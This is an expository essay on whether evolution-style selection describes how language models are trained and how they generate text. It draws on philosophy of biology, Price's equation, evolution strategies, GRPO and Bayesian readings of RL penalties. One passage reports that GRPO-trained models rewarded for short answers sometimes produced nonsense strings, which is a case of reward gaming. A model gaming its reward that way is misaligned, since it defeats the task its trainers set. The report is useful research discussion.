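In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell extended the idea beyond biology, proposing that creative thought and all other ways of gaining knowledge depend on "blind variation and selective retention", in which people try out ideas without knowing which will work and keep the ones that do. In 1981 the behaviourist B. F. Skinner applied one pattern to evolution, learning and culture, in which consequences determine which organisms leave descendants, which actions a person repeats and which customs a group keeps. Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation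 and Selection*, later called selection the form of explanation best suited to "fit", where one thing has come to match another.

Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, reports that Campbell never defined "blind" exactly and later tried to replace it with "unjustified". The word did not mean "random", although Simonton once treated the two as equivalent and has since called that a mistake. Simonton now treats blindness as a matter of degree and measures its opposite, "sightedness", by the formula $s=puv$. Here $p$ is the initial probability that a person produces the idea, $u$ is how useful it turns out to be, and $v$ is how well the person knew that in advance. All three run from 0 to 1, so an idea with $p=0.1$, $u=0.9$ and $v=0.5$ has a sightedness of 0.045.

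### Three conditions

A general definition of selection doesn't require variation to be blind. In *Selection Type Theories*, Darden and Cain (1989) looked for the structure shared by theories of natural selection, of how the immune system produces antibodies, and of how the brain adapts to signals. They concluded that a theory of selection can leave out how the variants arose, as long as the variants exist beforehand. In their account, individuals in a shared environment differ in some property, and this difference causes some to do better than others. Their standard case is the peppered moth. Near coal-burning factories, soot darkened the trees, so birds caught fewer of the dark moths and more of the pale ones.

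The causal link keeps the definition from being circular. If "selected" only meant "survived", "the fittest survive" would mean that the survivors survive. Darden and Cain also describe a case in which individuals differ but selection doesn't occur. Toads with longer tongues can catch insects from further away, but where there are plenty of insects, every toad gets enough to eat, so tongue length doesn't affect how the toads fare.

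The candidates must also face the same test. Darden and Cain quote the philosopher Elliott Sober on two populations at opposite ends of the universe. One may grow faster than the other, but nothing acts on both, so it makes no sense to say that they took part in one selection process. Gabora (2013) makes a similar objection to treating Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* as a population from which he selected. Each sketch changed the standard by which Picasso judged the next, so he did not judge them all by the same one.

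These accounts suggest three conditions for selection:

1. There is a candidate set, meaning two or more alternatives that exist and differ from each other.
2. There is a criterion, meaning some difference between the candidates that causes them to fare differently under a common test.
3. The process keeps some candidates and drops others, or makes some more common relative to the rest.

The second half of the last condition matters because selection, unlike filtering, need not remove anything. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, imagines ten healthy birds arriving on an island with abundant food. One pair digests food twice as fast as the others, which leaves it more time to breed. All the birds have offspring, but the fast pair's genes spread through the population.

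### Selection of a thing, selection for a property

Sober's 1984 book *The Nature of Selection* describes a child's toy that works as a sieve. As Luque explains it, the toy has several levels with holes that get narrower towards the bottom. A child puts in balls of different sizes and shakes it, and only the smallest reach the lowest level. All the smallest balls happen to be green, so the toy has selected green balls, but it selected them because of their size, not their colour.

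Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection *for* a trait from selection *of* a trait. There is selection for a trait if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait if individuals with it do better on average, for whatever reason. The toy selects for smallness, and there is selection of both smallness and greenness.

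The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this distinction has no basis in nature. He said that if two traits always occur together, only a law of nature or a mind with a preference could make it true that selection favoured one rather than the other, and evolution has neither. Sober replied that "selection for" is about causes, and that causes are facts like any others. Fodor had already granted that the toy's mechanism determines whether the balls are selected for size or colour, since it would stop a large green ball. Sober asked why mechanisms in nature could not also determine which trait is selected for in moths.

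The distinction also applies to a computer that checks answers. In the three-answer example, suppose the model always gives a long explanation with the correct answer, C, and a short one with A or B. A checker that reads only the final letter and keeps the correct answers will keep only long replies. This is selection for correctness and selection of long replies. The surviving replies alone are not enough to tell whether the checker responds to correctness or length. Finding out would require looking at how the checker works or giving it a short correct reply.

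### One round or many

Selection can stop after one round. In *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of *Without Miracles*, Cziko (1995) gives the example of someone with ten keys to try on a locked door. If none of them fits, trying them all won't open the door, because selection can only choose from what is already there. Darden and Cain mention "election" as a possible name for theories in which nothing reproduces after the choice.

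In cumulative selection, the survivors of each round supply the variants for the next. This requires some form of inheritance, unlike a single pass through a sieve. Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) quotes a well-known formulation with three parts: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, biologists use "natural selection" narrowly to mean one cause that contributes to evolution, and broadly to mean the whole cycle of variation, inheritance and reproduction.

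Cumulative selection also needs a criterion that gives credit for partial success. In another of Cziko's examples, a thief tries to guess the four-digit code of a stolen bank card. There are 10,000 possible codes, and a wrong guess gives no clue to the right one, so the thief can only try them one by one. If the cash machine instead beeped once for each correct digit, the thief could vary one digit at a time, keep each improvement and find the code in at most 40 attempts.

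One thing can come to fit another without any selection. Cziko describes making a key by pushing a blank piece of brass into a lock and filing it wherever the lock leaves marks. The lock shapes the key directly, and nobody compares one key with another. Cziko calls this "instruction" and puts backpropagation, the usual method of computing changes to a neural network's parameters, in the same category.

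### Measuring selection

In 1970 George Price published an equation that describes the effect of selection on the average of any trait. Suppose candidate $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the population, has trait value $z_i$ and leaves $w_i$ copies, counting itself if it survives. If the copies are exact, the candidate's new share is $p_iw_i/\bar w$, where $\bar w$ is the average number of copies. The average trait therefore changes by

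$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\sum_i p_iw_iz_i}{\bar w}-\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

The covariance in the numerator is positive if candidates with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. Price's full equation has a second term for differences between parents and their offspring. This term is zero when the copies are exact.

Luque describes a computer game that starts with one blue ball and one red ball. In each round every blue ball makes two copies of itself, every red ball makes one, and no ball disappears. After one round there are three blue balls and two red ones. Let $z$ be 1 for blue and 0 for red. Then $\bar w=2.5$ and the covariance is $1.5-2.5\times0.5=0.25$, so the blue share rises by $0.25/2.5=0.1$, from 50 to 60 per cent. After another round, nine of the thirteen balls are blue, or about 69 per cent.

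The equation measures only the association between a trait and success. If every blue ball also had a stripe, the share of striped balls would rise by 0.1 too, so the calculation cannot distinguish selection for colour from selection for stripes. It would also give the same result if luck alone had left three blue balls and two red ones. Biologists call changes due to chance "drift". Darden and Cain adopt the term "sorting" for any difference in how variants fare, whatever the cause, so it covers both selection and drift. A covariance above zero therefore shows sorting, but showing selection also requires a causal argument.

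A second measure is how much a choice narrows the possibilities. Picking one of $N$ equally likely candidates contributes $\log_2 N$ bits, and each bit halves the set. Choosing one of eight equally likely continuations of a story contributes three bits, and ten such choices contribute thirty. Janus, who wrote *Simulators*, has used this measure to report how much a human contributed to text that a model wrote.

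Readers need figures like these because curation is easy to describe vaguely. *Language Ex Machina* introduces a document written by a language model, in which a human curator chose which passages the model continued from. The curator says the standards were high, which could mean keeping one passage in two (one bit per choice) or one in 1,024 (ten bits). In the second case, far more of the document's quality may be due to the curator.

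Likewise, a filter that passes a fraction $f$ of the candidates contributes $\log_2(1/f)$ bits. In the three-answer example, one reply in ten is correct, so keeping only correct replies contributes about 3.3 bits. If the model were right nine times in ten, the same filter would contribute only about 0.15 bits, so selection adds less when the candidates are better to begin with. Bits don't measure quality, though, and a curator who always picked the worst of eight passages would still contribute three bits. The formula also assumes a criterion, since picking one of the eight at random would narrow the set just as much without selecting for anything.

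### Trying options or acting once

Counting bits requires knowing what the alternatives were, which is unclear for many goal-directed systems. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made this point in *Selection vs Control* (2019). Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed measuring optimisation by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Demski argues that this measure covers two different kinds of process.

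A selector can produce any candidate, find out how good it is and then try another. Earlier attempts don't affect how good the later candidates are, and only the final choice counts. For Demski, the simplest selector is a filter, which has only one round, and this limits its power. A controller acts in the world and takes a single path through it. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to correct its course but cannot fly ten routes and keep the best. The routes it did not take are hypothetical, so any count of them depends on what one imagines. The forum post *Control vs Selection* describes a selector with the same task as the missile, a device that could teleport someone to any point in space and back until they found the target.

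A thermostat is also a controller, but it does not meet all three conditions for selection. It turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm. Although there are two options and a set temperature determines which one occurs, the thermostat never tries both options or compares their results.

Many systems both select and control. A chess program is a controller because it cannot take back a move once it has played it. To choose each move, it evaluates a large number of possible moves, which is selection. Demski observes that putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to build a powerful controller. The search can only be as good as the program's model of the game or the world, but the controller's success depends on what actually happens.

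Demski doesn't offer a formal definition and finds exceptions to several possible ones. A thermostat with perfect feedback, for example, would still not be a selector. Natural selection is selection, though it happens live in the world, where every outcome has real consequences. Demski considers whether the two words might describe two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and admits to still being somewhat confused. For language models, the useful question is whether a process ever had alternatives to compare. Writing one reply and sending it is more like the missile's flight, while writing several and keeping the best is selection.

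### The triviality objection

Sceptics can object that anything with an output "selects" it from the outputs it did not give. A calculator with an eight-digit display shows 56 when someone types in 7 × 8. The display can show 99,999,999 other whole numbers, so someone applying the formula carelessly would credit the calculator with more than 26 bits of selection. If that counts as selection, every mathematical function selects, and saying that a language model does is true but uninformative.

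Critics made a similar complaint about Campbell's theory, saying it made it true by definition that knowledge must come from trial and error. Cziko replies that the theory could be false, since one can imagine people gaining knowledge through prayer, or by passively absorbing associations between ideas. This answers the complaint against Campbell's bold claim, but defending a theory can still make it trivial. *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* (2010) examines three attempts to defend the theory while admitting that existing knowledge guides people's new ideas. It rejects all three, one of them because it makes the theory trivial. It concludes that the two sides mostly agree on the facts and disagree about whether to describe them in Darwinian terms. The dispute over "selection" and "prediction" could easily become a disagreement about terms too.

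The three conditions exclude the calculator, which never produces the other numbers or compares them with anything. A program that looks for a factor of 91 by trying 2, 3, 5 and 7 in turn does select, because it rejects the first three, which leave a remainder, and keeps 7, which doesn't. The criterion also affects the result, since a program that kept the first number leaving a remainder of one would stop at 2. A table that listed 7 beside 91 would give the same answer as the original program without selecting, so answers alone can't establish that something selects. Anyone who claims that a process selects has to identify the real alternatives and the criterion that compares them, and show that a different criterion could have led to a different result.

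Bayesian conditioning, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, is a harder case. Suppose a drawer contains a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone picks one at random, tosses it and gets heads. The two-headed coin was certain to land heads and the fair coin had an even chance, so the probability that the two-headed coin was picked rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Price's equation gives the same rise if we treat the probability of heads under each hypothesis as that hypothesis's number of copies. The covariance is 0.125 and the average number of copies is 0.75, so the rise is 0.125/0.75, or 1/6.

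Whether this is selection depends on how it happens. A computer that stores both hypotheses and reweights each according to the evidence meets all three conditions. If a person's confidence changed as the formula describes, but the person never considered the alternatives, the process resembles selection only in its arithmetic. Selecting among hypotheses can also be a way of making predictions. When the computer reweights the hypotheses, its probability that the next toss of the same coin will land heads rises from 0.75 to about 0.83, and further tosses could show that this estimate is poor.

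Bottou and Schölkopf's description of language models in *Borges and AI* (2023) makes them look like selectors. Drawing on the stories of Jorge Luis Borges, they imagine an infinite collection of every text that a person could read and at least roughly understand. A machine reads the words on a paper tape, finds a random place in the collection where those words occur, and adds the next word from that place to the tape. It then repeats the process with the longer tape. Each new word narrows the set of texts that could still follow.

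In this imaginary machine, the narrowing meets the three conditions. The texts are the candidates, and the machine drops those that don't match the tape. But the word that narrows the collection comes from a random draw. Suppose the collection contains ten matching places, and the next word is A in six of them, B in three and C in one. Over many runs, the machine prints A about 60 per cent of the time. A continuation's chance of surviving is just its share of the matching places. By Darden and Cain's distinction, the draw is sorting by chance, like drift, and the machine then keeps the texts that agree with the result.

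A real model doesn't contain the infinite collection of texts. Bottou and Schölkopf compare the collection to the number π, which a computer can approximate without writing down all its digits. A mathematical description of a real model may mention infinitely many texts, but this doesn't show that the model chooses among them. The description could still help us work out what the model will write, even if no part of the model contains the alternatives.

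Bottou and Schölkopf point out that someone using a language model can go back to an earlier point and take another path, which a missile cannot do. Going back produces real alternatives, but something still has to compare them. In their picture, the machine adds only what the story requires, whether or not it is true. They suggest that people may need to build separate "verification machines" to check its stories against things like train timetables. A verification machine that rejected every story with a wrong departure time would select for accuracy about trains.

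## Whether training is selection

Premise 1 of the argument for "selection" is that training selects among possible behaviours. The most direct objection is a comment under *Optimisation*, a post that lists gradient descent on Atari games as a selective process. The commenter points out that the other processes on the list start with a varied population and remove some of its members, whereas gradient descent has "no pool of candidates, no acceptance / rejection, no competition".

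The training program repeatedly adjusts a single set of parameters and never builds a second network to compare with the first.

One reply suggests treating every small step that the program could take as a candidate, with the gradient deciding between them. This has some mathematical support, because of all steps of the same tiny length, the one straight down the gradient lowers the loss most. Gradient descent therefore takes the step that would win a comparison, but no comparison takes place. The other steps are hypothetical, like the routes that Demski's missile did not fly. The reply is more convincing when it compares gradient descent with natural selection in general terms: both make local changes, with little or no foresight, in a space with a huge number of dimensions.

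Another commenter suggests that the candidates for selection are small circuits inside the network. A network with random parameters would already contain many of these, and training would strengthen the useful ones. The commenter thinks this would explain why most parameters are zero after training. Someone else replies that, as far as they know, it is "just false".

Even if gradient descent is not literally selection, it might produce the same results. Researchers have tested this by training networks through actual selection and comparing the outcomes.

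### Guessing the parameters

The crudest way to train a network is to guess its parameters. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew parameters at random, checked whether the network classified every training example correctly, and drew again if it did not. This meets all three conditions for selection, though it has only one round. The networks are the candidates, fitting the data is the criterion, and the program discards those that fail.

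The team's slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, describe the experiment. The network was LeNet, a small image classifier, with more than 10,000 parameters, each drawn between −1 and 1. Given 2 to 32 training examples, it had to tell apart two classes of handwritten digits or small photographs, and it was tested on 10,000 images. LeNet is flexible enough to classify every training example correctly and every test image wrongly, so passing the check did not guarantee accuracy on new images. Even so, the guessed networks did about as well on the test as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which works through the data in small random batches.

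Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training losses, because guessing mostly finds networks that only just fit the data. Without this restriction, SGD does much better. Guessing also quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. If a random network had an even chance of being right on each example, about one in 4.3 billion would get all 32 right. For larger training sets, the team used searches that make small changes to the best network so far. These also did about as well as SGD, but according to the slides, they don't directly test the volume hypothesis. This is the team's proposed explanation, that the parameter settings that generalise well take up far more volume than the other settings that fit the data.

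Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made a similar comparison with 10,000 training images. Their Bayesian posterior was the distribution produced by sampling parameters at random and keeping only the settings that fit the training data. They could not sample it directly, so they estimated it with a Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation to very wide networks. In their main experiment, they used SGD to train a network to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. They repeated the training a million times from different starting points and recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 test images.

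There are about $10^{30}$ ways to label 100 images as odd or even. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both methods. The 913 labellings that appeared in both samples made up 97.7 per cent of the SGD results and 99.96 per cent of the Bayesian ones. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Bayesian estimate. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other kinds of network and other versions of SGD, with smaller differences that depended on training settings such as the batch size.

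According to the slides, wider guessed networks did better, but Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the benefit of width comes from SGD. When they made networks deeper instead, guessed and SGD-trained networks behaved alike, and both got worse. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, a theoretical paper from 2025, calls the volume hypothesis an open question for wide and deep networks.

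Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a version of the hypothesis for networks drawn uniformly from all those that fit the data. If a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can explain the data, then a random large network of width $W$ and depth $D$ that fits $n$ examples has an error rate of at most roughly $wdWD/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof shows that the small network can be built into the large one in so many ways that the resulting settings take up more of the parameter space than those that fit the data but generalise badly. They note that drawing networks this way is not feasible in practice.

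These results support the claim that gradient descent often finds what selection from an enormous pool would find, at least for small classifiers. But they are not strong evidence that selection explains why the networks generalise. If most parameter settings that fit the data also generalise, they do so mainly because of how the network turns parameters into behaviour, and many training methods would work.

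### Mutation in small steps

Natural selection acts on modified copies of existing organisms, not on organisms drawn from scratch, so gradual mutation is a fairer comparison. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a procedure that does reject some changes. The program adds a small random number to every parameter of a network. If the loss falls, it keeps the change. If the loss rises by $\Delta L$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-k\Delta L}$, where $k$ sets how strict the test is, and otherwise goes back to the old network.

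For a tiny mutation $\epsilon$, the loss changes by about $\epsilon\cdot\nabla L$, where $\nabla L$ is the gradient. If the program accepted every mutation, they would average out to no movement at all. The only bias comes from uphill mutations, which it refuses with probability of about $k\,\epsilon\cdot\nabla L$. Half of all mutations are uphill, so if each random number has variance $\sigma^2$, the average movement is

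$$\mathbb{E}[\text{move}]=-\frac{k\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla L$$

This is a step of gradient descent, so repeated selection between a network and its mutant follows the gradient on average, although the program never computes it. If the program rejects every mutation that increases the loss, the average direction is the same, but the length of the step no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on networks with 90 and 7,489 parameters that were learning a sine curve. With small mutations, the average of 1,000 evolving copies of the first network, and of 100 copies of the second, stayed close to the path of gradient descent, though a single copy can stray far from it. In a test with a wider network and a less strict rule, individual runs looked little like gradient descent, and only the average matched. The correspondence breaks down for larger mutations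 and doesn't cover populations whose members exchange information.

The commenter is right that gradient descent lacks rejection, but adding rejection need not change the average path of training. Rejection does add noise, which matters more in a large network. A random direction in a space of a billion dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so almost all of each mutation is unrelated to the task.

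### Evolving a language model

Until recently, researchers assumed that a language model had too many parameters for this kind of search. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied it to all the parameters of models with up to 8 billion. In each round, the program makes 30 copies of the model and adds a different set of random changes, $\epsilon_n$, to each copy. It scores the copies on the same task and rescales the scores to have an average of zero. Then it updates the parameters $\theta$ of the model:

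$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\frac{\alpha}{30}\sum_{n=1}^{30}Z_n\,\epsilon_n$$

Here $Z_n$ is the rescaled score of copy $n$ and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Each copy always writes its most likely next token, so any difference in scores comes from the parameters. Unlike gradient descent, this method has a pool of competing copies. But no copy survives whole, because the update moves the model towards the changes in copies that did well and away from those in copies that did badly.

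The main test was Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with two standard reinforcement learning methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers that beat their group's average more likely. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters started at 10.0 per cent accuracy and reached 20.1 per cent with PPO, 32.5 per cent with the better GRPO setting, and 60.5 per cent with evolution strategies.

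The methods also differed in how their models earned reward. When the team rewarded only short answers, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced brief strings of nonsense symbols unless a strong enough penalty kept them close to the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies never did this, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the noise added to the parameters prevents it. A trick that scores well at one exact parameter setting will fail in most of the slightly altered copies, so the average score favours solutions that still work after small changes.

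Evolution strategies' lead in accuracy has not held up well. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared the same evolution strategies code with a different implementation of GRPO. On Countdown with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qiu and colleagues had reported 37.3 per cent for evolution strategies and at most 14.8 per cent for GRPO. Abdi and colleagues got 53.0 per cent for evolution strategies and 56.4 per cent for GRPO. GRPO came out ahead in seven of their eight comparisons, usually by less than five points. These experiments therefore don't show that selecting parameters is the stronger method.

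Evolution strategies and GRPO differ more clearly in their effects on the rest of the model. Abdi and colleagues kept training on Countdown after accuracy levelled off at about 200 rounds, and tracked the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The score fell by about 10 per cent from its best with evolution strategies but stayed stable with GRPO. After 500 rounds, evolution strategies had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

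Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explained the extra distance. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks in turn. The two methods reached similar accuracy, but evolution strategies moved the parameters 87 to 107 times as far, in a direction almost at right angles to the movement under GRPO. Their theory is that most parameter changes don't affect the task, so the scores neither favour nor oppose them, and they build up like the steps of a random walk. After $T$ rounds with $N$ copies of a model with $d$ parameters, the squared distance should be about

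$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2\approx\frac{\alpha^2dT}{N}$$

In their first task, $\alpha$ was 0.00075, $T$ was 100 and $N$ was 30. With $d$ at 4 billion, the formula gives a distance of about 87, and they measured 87.28. So nearly all the movement was what biologists would call drift, and only a small part was useful. GRPO left about 88 per cent of the parameters almost unchanged, compared with only 2 to 4 per cent for evolution strategies. After the four tasks, the evolved model's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, had fallen from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while the GRPO model's had risen to 78.3. However, the evolved model did better on a test of following instructions.

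This drift is the best evidence that the commenter's distinction matters in practice. Two models can be equally accurate on a task even though one has accumulated a large amount of random change through real selection. The models people use got their parameters from gradient methods, so "selection" among parameter settings describes them only by analogy.

A single round of selection can also seem to improve a language model. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola made many randomly altered copies of a pretrained model, kept those that scored best on a task, and had them vote on each answer. With large models this was competitive with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies, but in small models the useful copies were too rare to find by chance. Voting may account for much of the improvement. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) matched the results on strong models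 without changing the parameters, by sampling several answers and taking the most common one. But some of the altered copies do seem to be better. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) made 300 altered copies of each of 18 models, kept the best 20, and tested those on new questions. It found copies that did better on school mathematics for 12 of the models. Even here, the variation that makes selection possible depends on earlier training by gradient descent.

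### Selection among answers

Premise 1 is better supported when the candidates are answers. GRPO meets all three conditions: the model writes several answers to one question, the same scorer scores them all, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. The improved model then writes the next round of answers, so the selection is cumulative.

Biologists call the rule for new shares behind Price's equation the replicator equation. With $x_i$ for the share of type $i$ and $f_i$ for its fitness, it reads

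$$x_i'=\frac{x_if_i}{\bar f},\qquad \bar f=\sum_jx_jf_j$$

Bayes' rule, for hypothesis $h_i$ and data $D$, reads

$$P(h_i\mid D)=\frac{P(h_i)\,P(D\mid h_i)}{P(D)},\qquad P(D)=\sum_jP(h_j)\,P(D\mid h_j)$$

The discrete replicator equation and Bayes' rule are the same equation, which is why Price's equation gave the right answer for the two coins. The old share corresponds to the prior probability, fitness to the likelihood of the data, and average fitness to the overall probability of the data. Shalizi pointed out the match in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), as Harper did independently in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009). *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) sets the two equations side by side.

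Bayes' rule is a simpler case of the replicator equation. In biology, a type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are, but the likelihood of the data under one hypothesis doesn't depend on how probable the other hypotheses are. Neither equation can introduce a new type or hypothesis, since a share or probability of zero stays at zero. Adding mutation to the replicator equation gives the Bayesian method for tracking something that changes over time, according to *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024).

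In the three-answer example, suppose that A and B each leave one copy and C, the correct answer, leaves two. The average is 1.1 copies, so the new shares are about 0.545, 0.273 and 0.182. If the advantage of C is smaller, the changes shrink but keep the same proportions. With a reward $r_i$ of 1 for C and 0 for the others, each answer changes in proportion to

$$p_i(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward, here 0.1. That gives −0.06 for A, −0.03 for B and +0.09 for C. The wrong answers lose probability at the same rate for their size, so A stays twice as likely as B.

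Reinforcement learning doesn't usually work like this. A network computes a score called a logit, $y_i$, for each answer and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i=e^{y_i}/\sum_je^{y_j}$. Policy gradient, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO, changes the logits in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Using the derivatives of the softmax, which *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out, the change in each logit comes to $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$. The three numbers are the same as before, but now they apply to logits. The probabilities then change by

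$$\Delta p_i\approx p_i\Big(\Delta y_i-\sum_jp_j\,\Delta y_j\Big)$$

A's logit falls by 0.06 and B's by 0.03. The average change, weighted by probability, is −0.036. B's logit falls by less than this average, so B's probability rises.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Change under the replicator equation | Change under policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | −0.0600 | −0.0144 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | −0.0300 | +0.0018 |
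| C | 0.1 | 1 | +0.0900 | +0.0126 |

The difference arises because policy gradient counts each answer's probability twice, once when changing the logits and again when turning them into probabilities. A common wrong answer is therefore pushed down much more strongly than a rare one, whose probability can briefly rise. With small steps, B starts to fall once C reaches about 0.13. This calculation gives every answer its own logit. In a real network, the answers share parameters, so changing one can affect the others in ways that neither column shows.

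The natural gradient removes the discrepancy. It finds the best step that changes the probabilities by a given small amount, while ordinary policy gradient finds the best small step in the logits. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that using the natural gradient cancels one of the two factors of $p_i$. The logits then change by $r_i-\bar r$, which is −0.1 for both A and B and +0.9 for C, and the probabilities follow the replicator equation. The correction makes training noisier. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) points out that a program which learns from sampled answers has to divide by each answer's probability to get the replicator update. C appears in only one attempt in ten, so its reward would be multiplied by ten.

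If fitness means reward, which is what the scorer measures, then the temporary rise of B shows that ordinary policy gradient departs from the textbook equation of selection. The equation could be made to fit by assigning B a fitness slightly above average, since B did become more common, but the same method would make any change in any set of probabilities count as selection. Policy gradient still meets the three conditions, which require only that the criterion makes some candidates more common relative to the rest, as it does here when C becomes more common relative to both A and B at every step.

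### Reward with a penalty

With $p_0$ for the starting distribution, the reward and penalty terms of the RLHF formula become

$$J(p)=\sum_ip_ir_i-\beta\sum_ip_i\log\frac{p_i}{p_{0,i}}$$

To find the best distribution, define

$$p^*_i=\frac{p_{0,i}\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_jp_{0,j}\,e^{r_j/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r_i=\beta\log(p^*_i/p_{0,i})+\beta\log Z$. Putting this into $J$ cancels the terms with $p_0$ and leaves

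$$J(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_ip_i\log\frac{p_i}{p^*_i}$$

The last sum is never negative, by the inequality used to prove that log loss is a proper scoring rule, and it is zero only when $p=p^*$. So the ideal end point is the starting distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one.

With $\beta$ at 0.5, the multiplier for C is $e^2$, or about 7.4. The weights are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.74, which give probabilities of 0.37 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.45 for C. A is still twice as likely as B. Policy gradient reaches the same probabilities if training continues long enough. Its first step is the one in the table, because the penalty's gradient is zero at the starting model. B would therefore rise slightly above 0.30 before falling to 0.18.

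A biologist could read this result as selection. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* gives a standard version of the replicator equation in which each step multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{r}$. Two such steps from the base model end exactly at 0.37, 0.18 and 0.45. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues gave the other reading in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). In their reading, the starting model is a prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood of some evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. Here the evidence would be 7.4 times as probable if the answer were C as if it were A or B. Korbak argues in his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), that this reading explains why the penalty belongs in the objective, since without it there would be no prior to update.

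Hubinger and colleagues say that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. They don't believe the formal result covers early stopping. Some training has no explicit penalty. For instance, Hoy and colleagues switched it off in their GRPO runs.

### The pretraining loss as a reward

So far the equations have connected selection with reinforcement learning. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, extended the connection to pretraining. Suppose that the next token in a text is $x$ and that the network gives token $a$ the probability $p(a)$. Pretraining moves the parameters along the gradient of $\log p(x)$, which one can also write as an average over tokens drawn from the network:

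$$\nabla\log p(x)=\sum_ap(a)\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}(a=x)}{p(a)}\right]\nabla\log p(a)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(a=x)$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other, so only the correct token's term in the sum is nonzero, and its two factors of $p(a)$ cancel. The right-hand side is the policy gradient formula, with the bracketed term as the reward. Cross-entropy training is therefore policy gradient with a reward of $1/p$ for the correct token and 0 for every other token, as long as the program holds the reward constant when it computes the gradient.

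Suppose a network gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the text continues with C. The reward for the token that appears is one divided by its probability, and the reward for the others is zero. C's reward is therefore 10, and the average reward, weighted by probability, is 1. The logits change by $p_i(r_i-1)$, which is −0.6 for A, −0.3 for B and +0.9 for C. If the text had continued with A, the reward for A would have been only 1.67. Fitness here is higher for a type when it is less common, which biology allows but Bayes' rule does not.

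That feature makes pretraining settle on estimates that match the text frequencies. If token $i$ follows in a fraction $q_i$ of texts, its average reward is $q_i/p_i$. Its probability rises when this reward is above 1, meaning that the network's probability for the token is too low, and falls when the reward is below 1. The rewards are equal only when $p_i=q_i$ for every token. One full step of the replicator equation with these rewards would give the text frequencies exactly, because multiplying $p_i$ by $q_i/p_i$ gives $q_i$.

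Wu and colleagues used the identity to design other rewards for pretraining. They trained models with 1 to 20 billion parameters and varied how strongly the reward favoured the correct token. Making the models more certain of the correct token led to better results in mathematics after reinforcement learning, even though more varied outputs might be expected to give reinforcement learning more to work with. The models' ability to predict text stayed about the same. Developers can therefore treat the pretraining loss as one choice from a family of rewards, and that choice affects the results of later reinforcement learning.

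The identity alone does not show that pretraining is selection. The formula averages over tokens drawn from the network, but the pretraining program draws none. It takes the next token from the text and computes the gradient directly. The identity also holds for any classifier with the same loss, including one that sorts photographs of cats and dogs. If rewriting the loss were enough, most of machine learning would be selection, and the term would not distinguish language models from other models. The match between Bayes' rule and the replicator equation is equally broad in the other direction, since it would let us describe natural selection as inference, including birds eating moths as an inference about soot.

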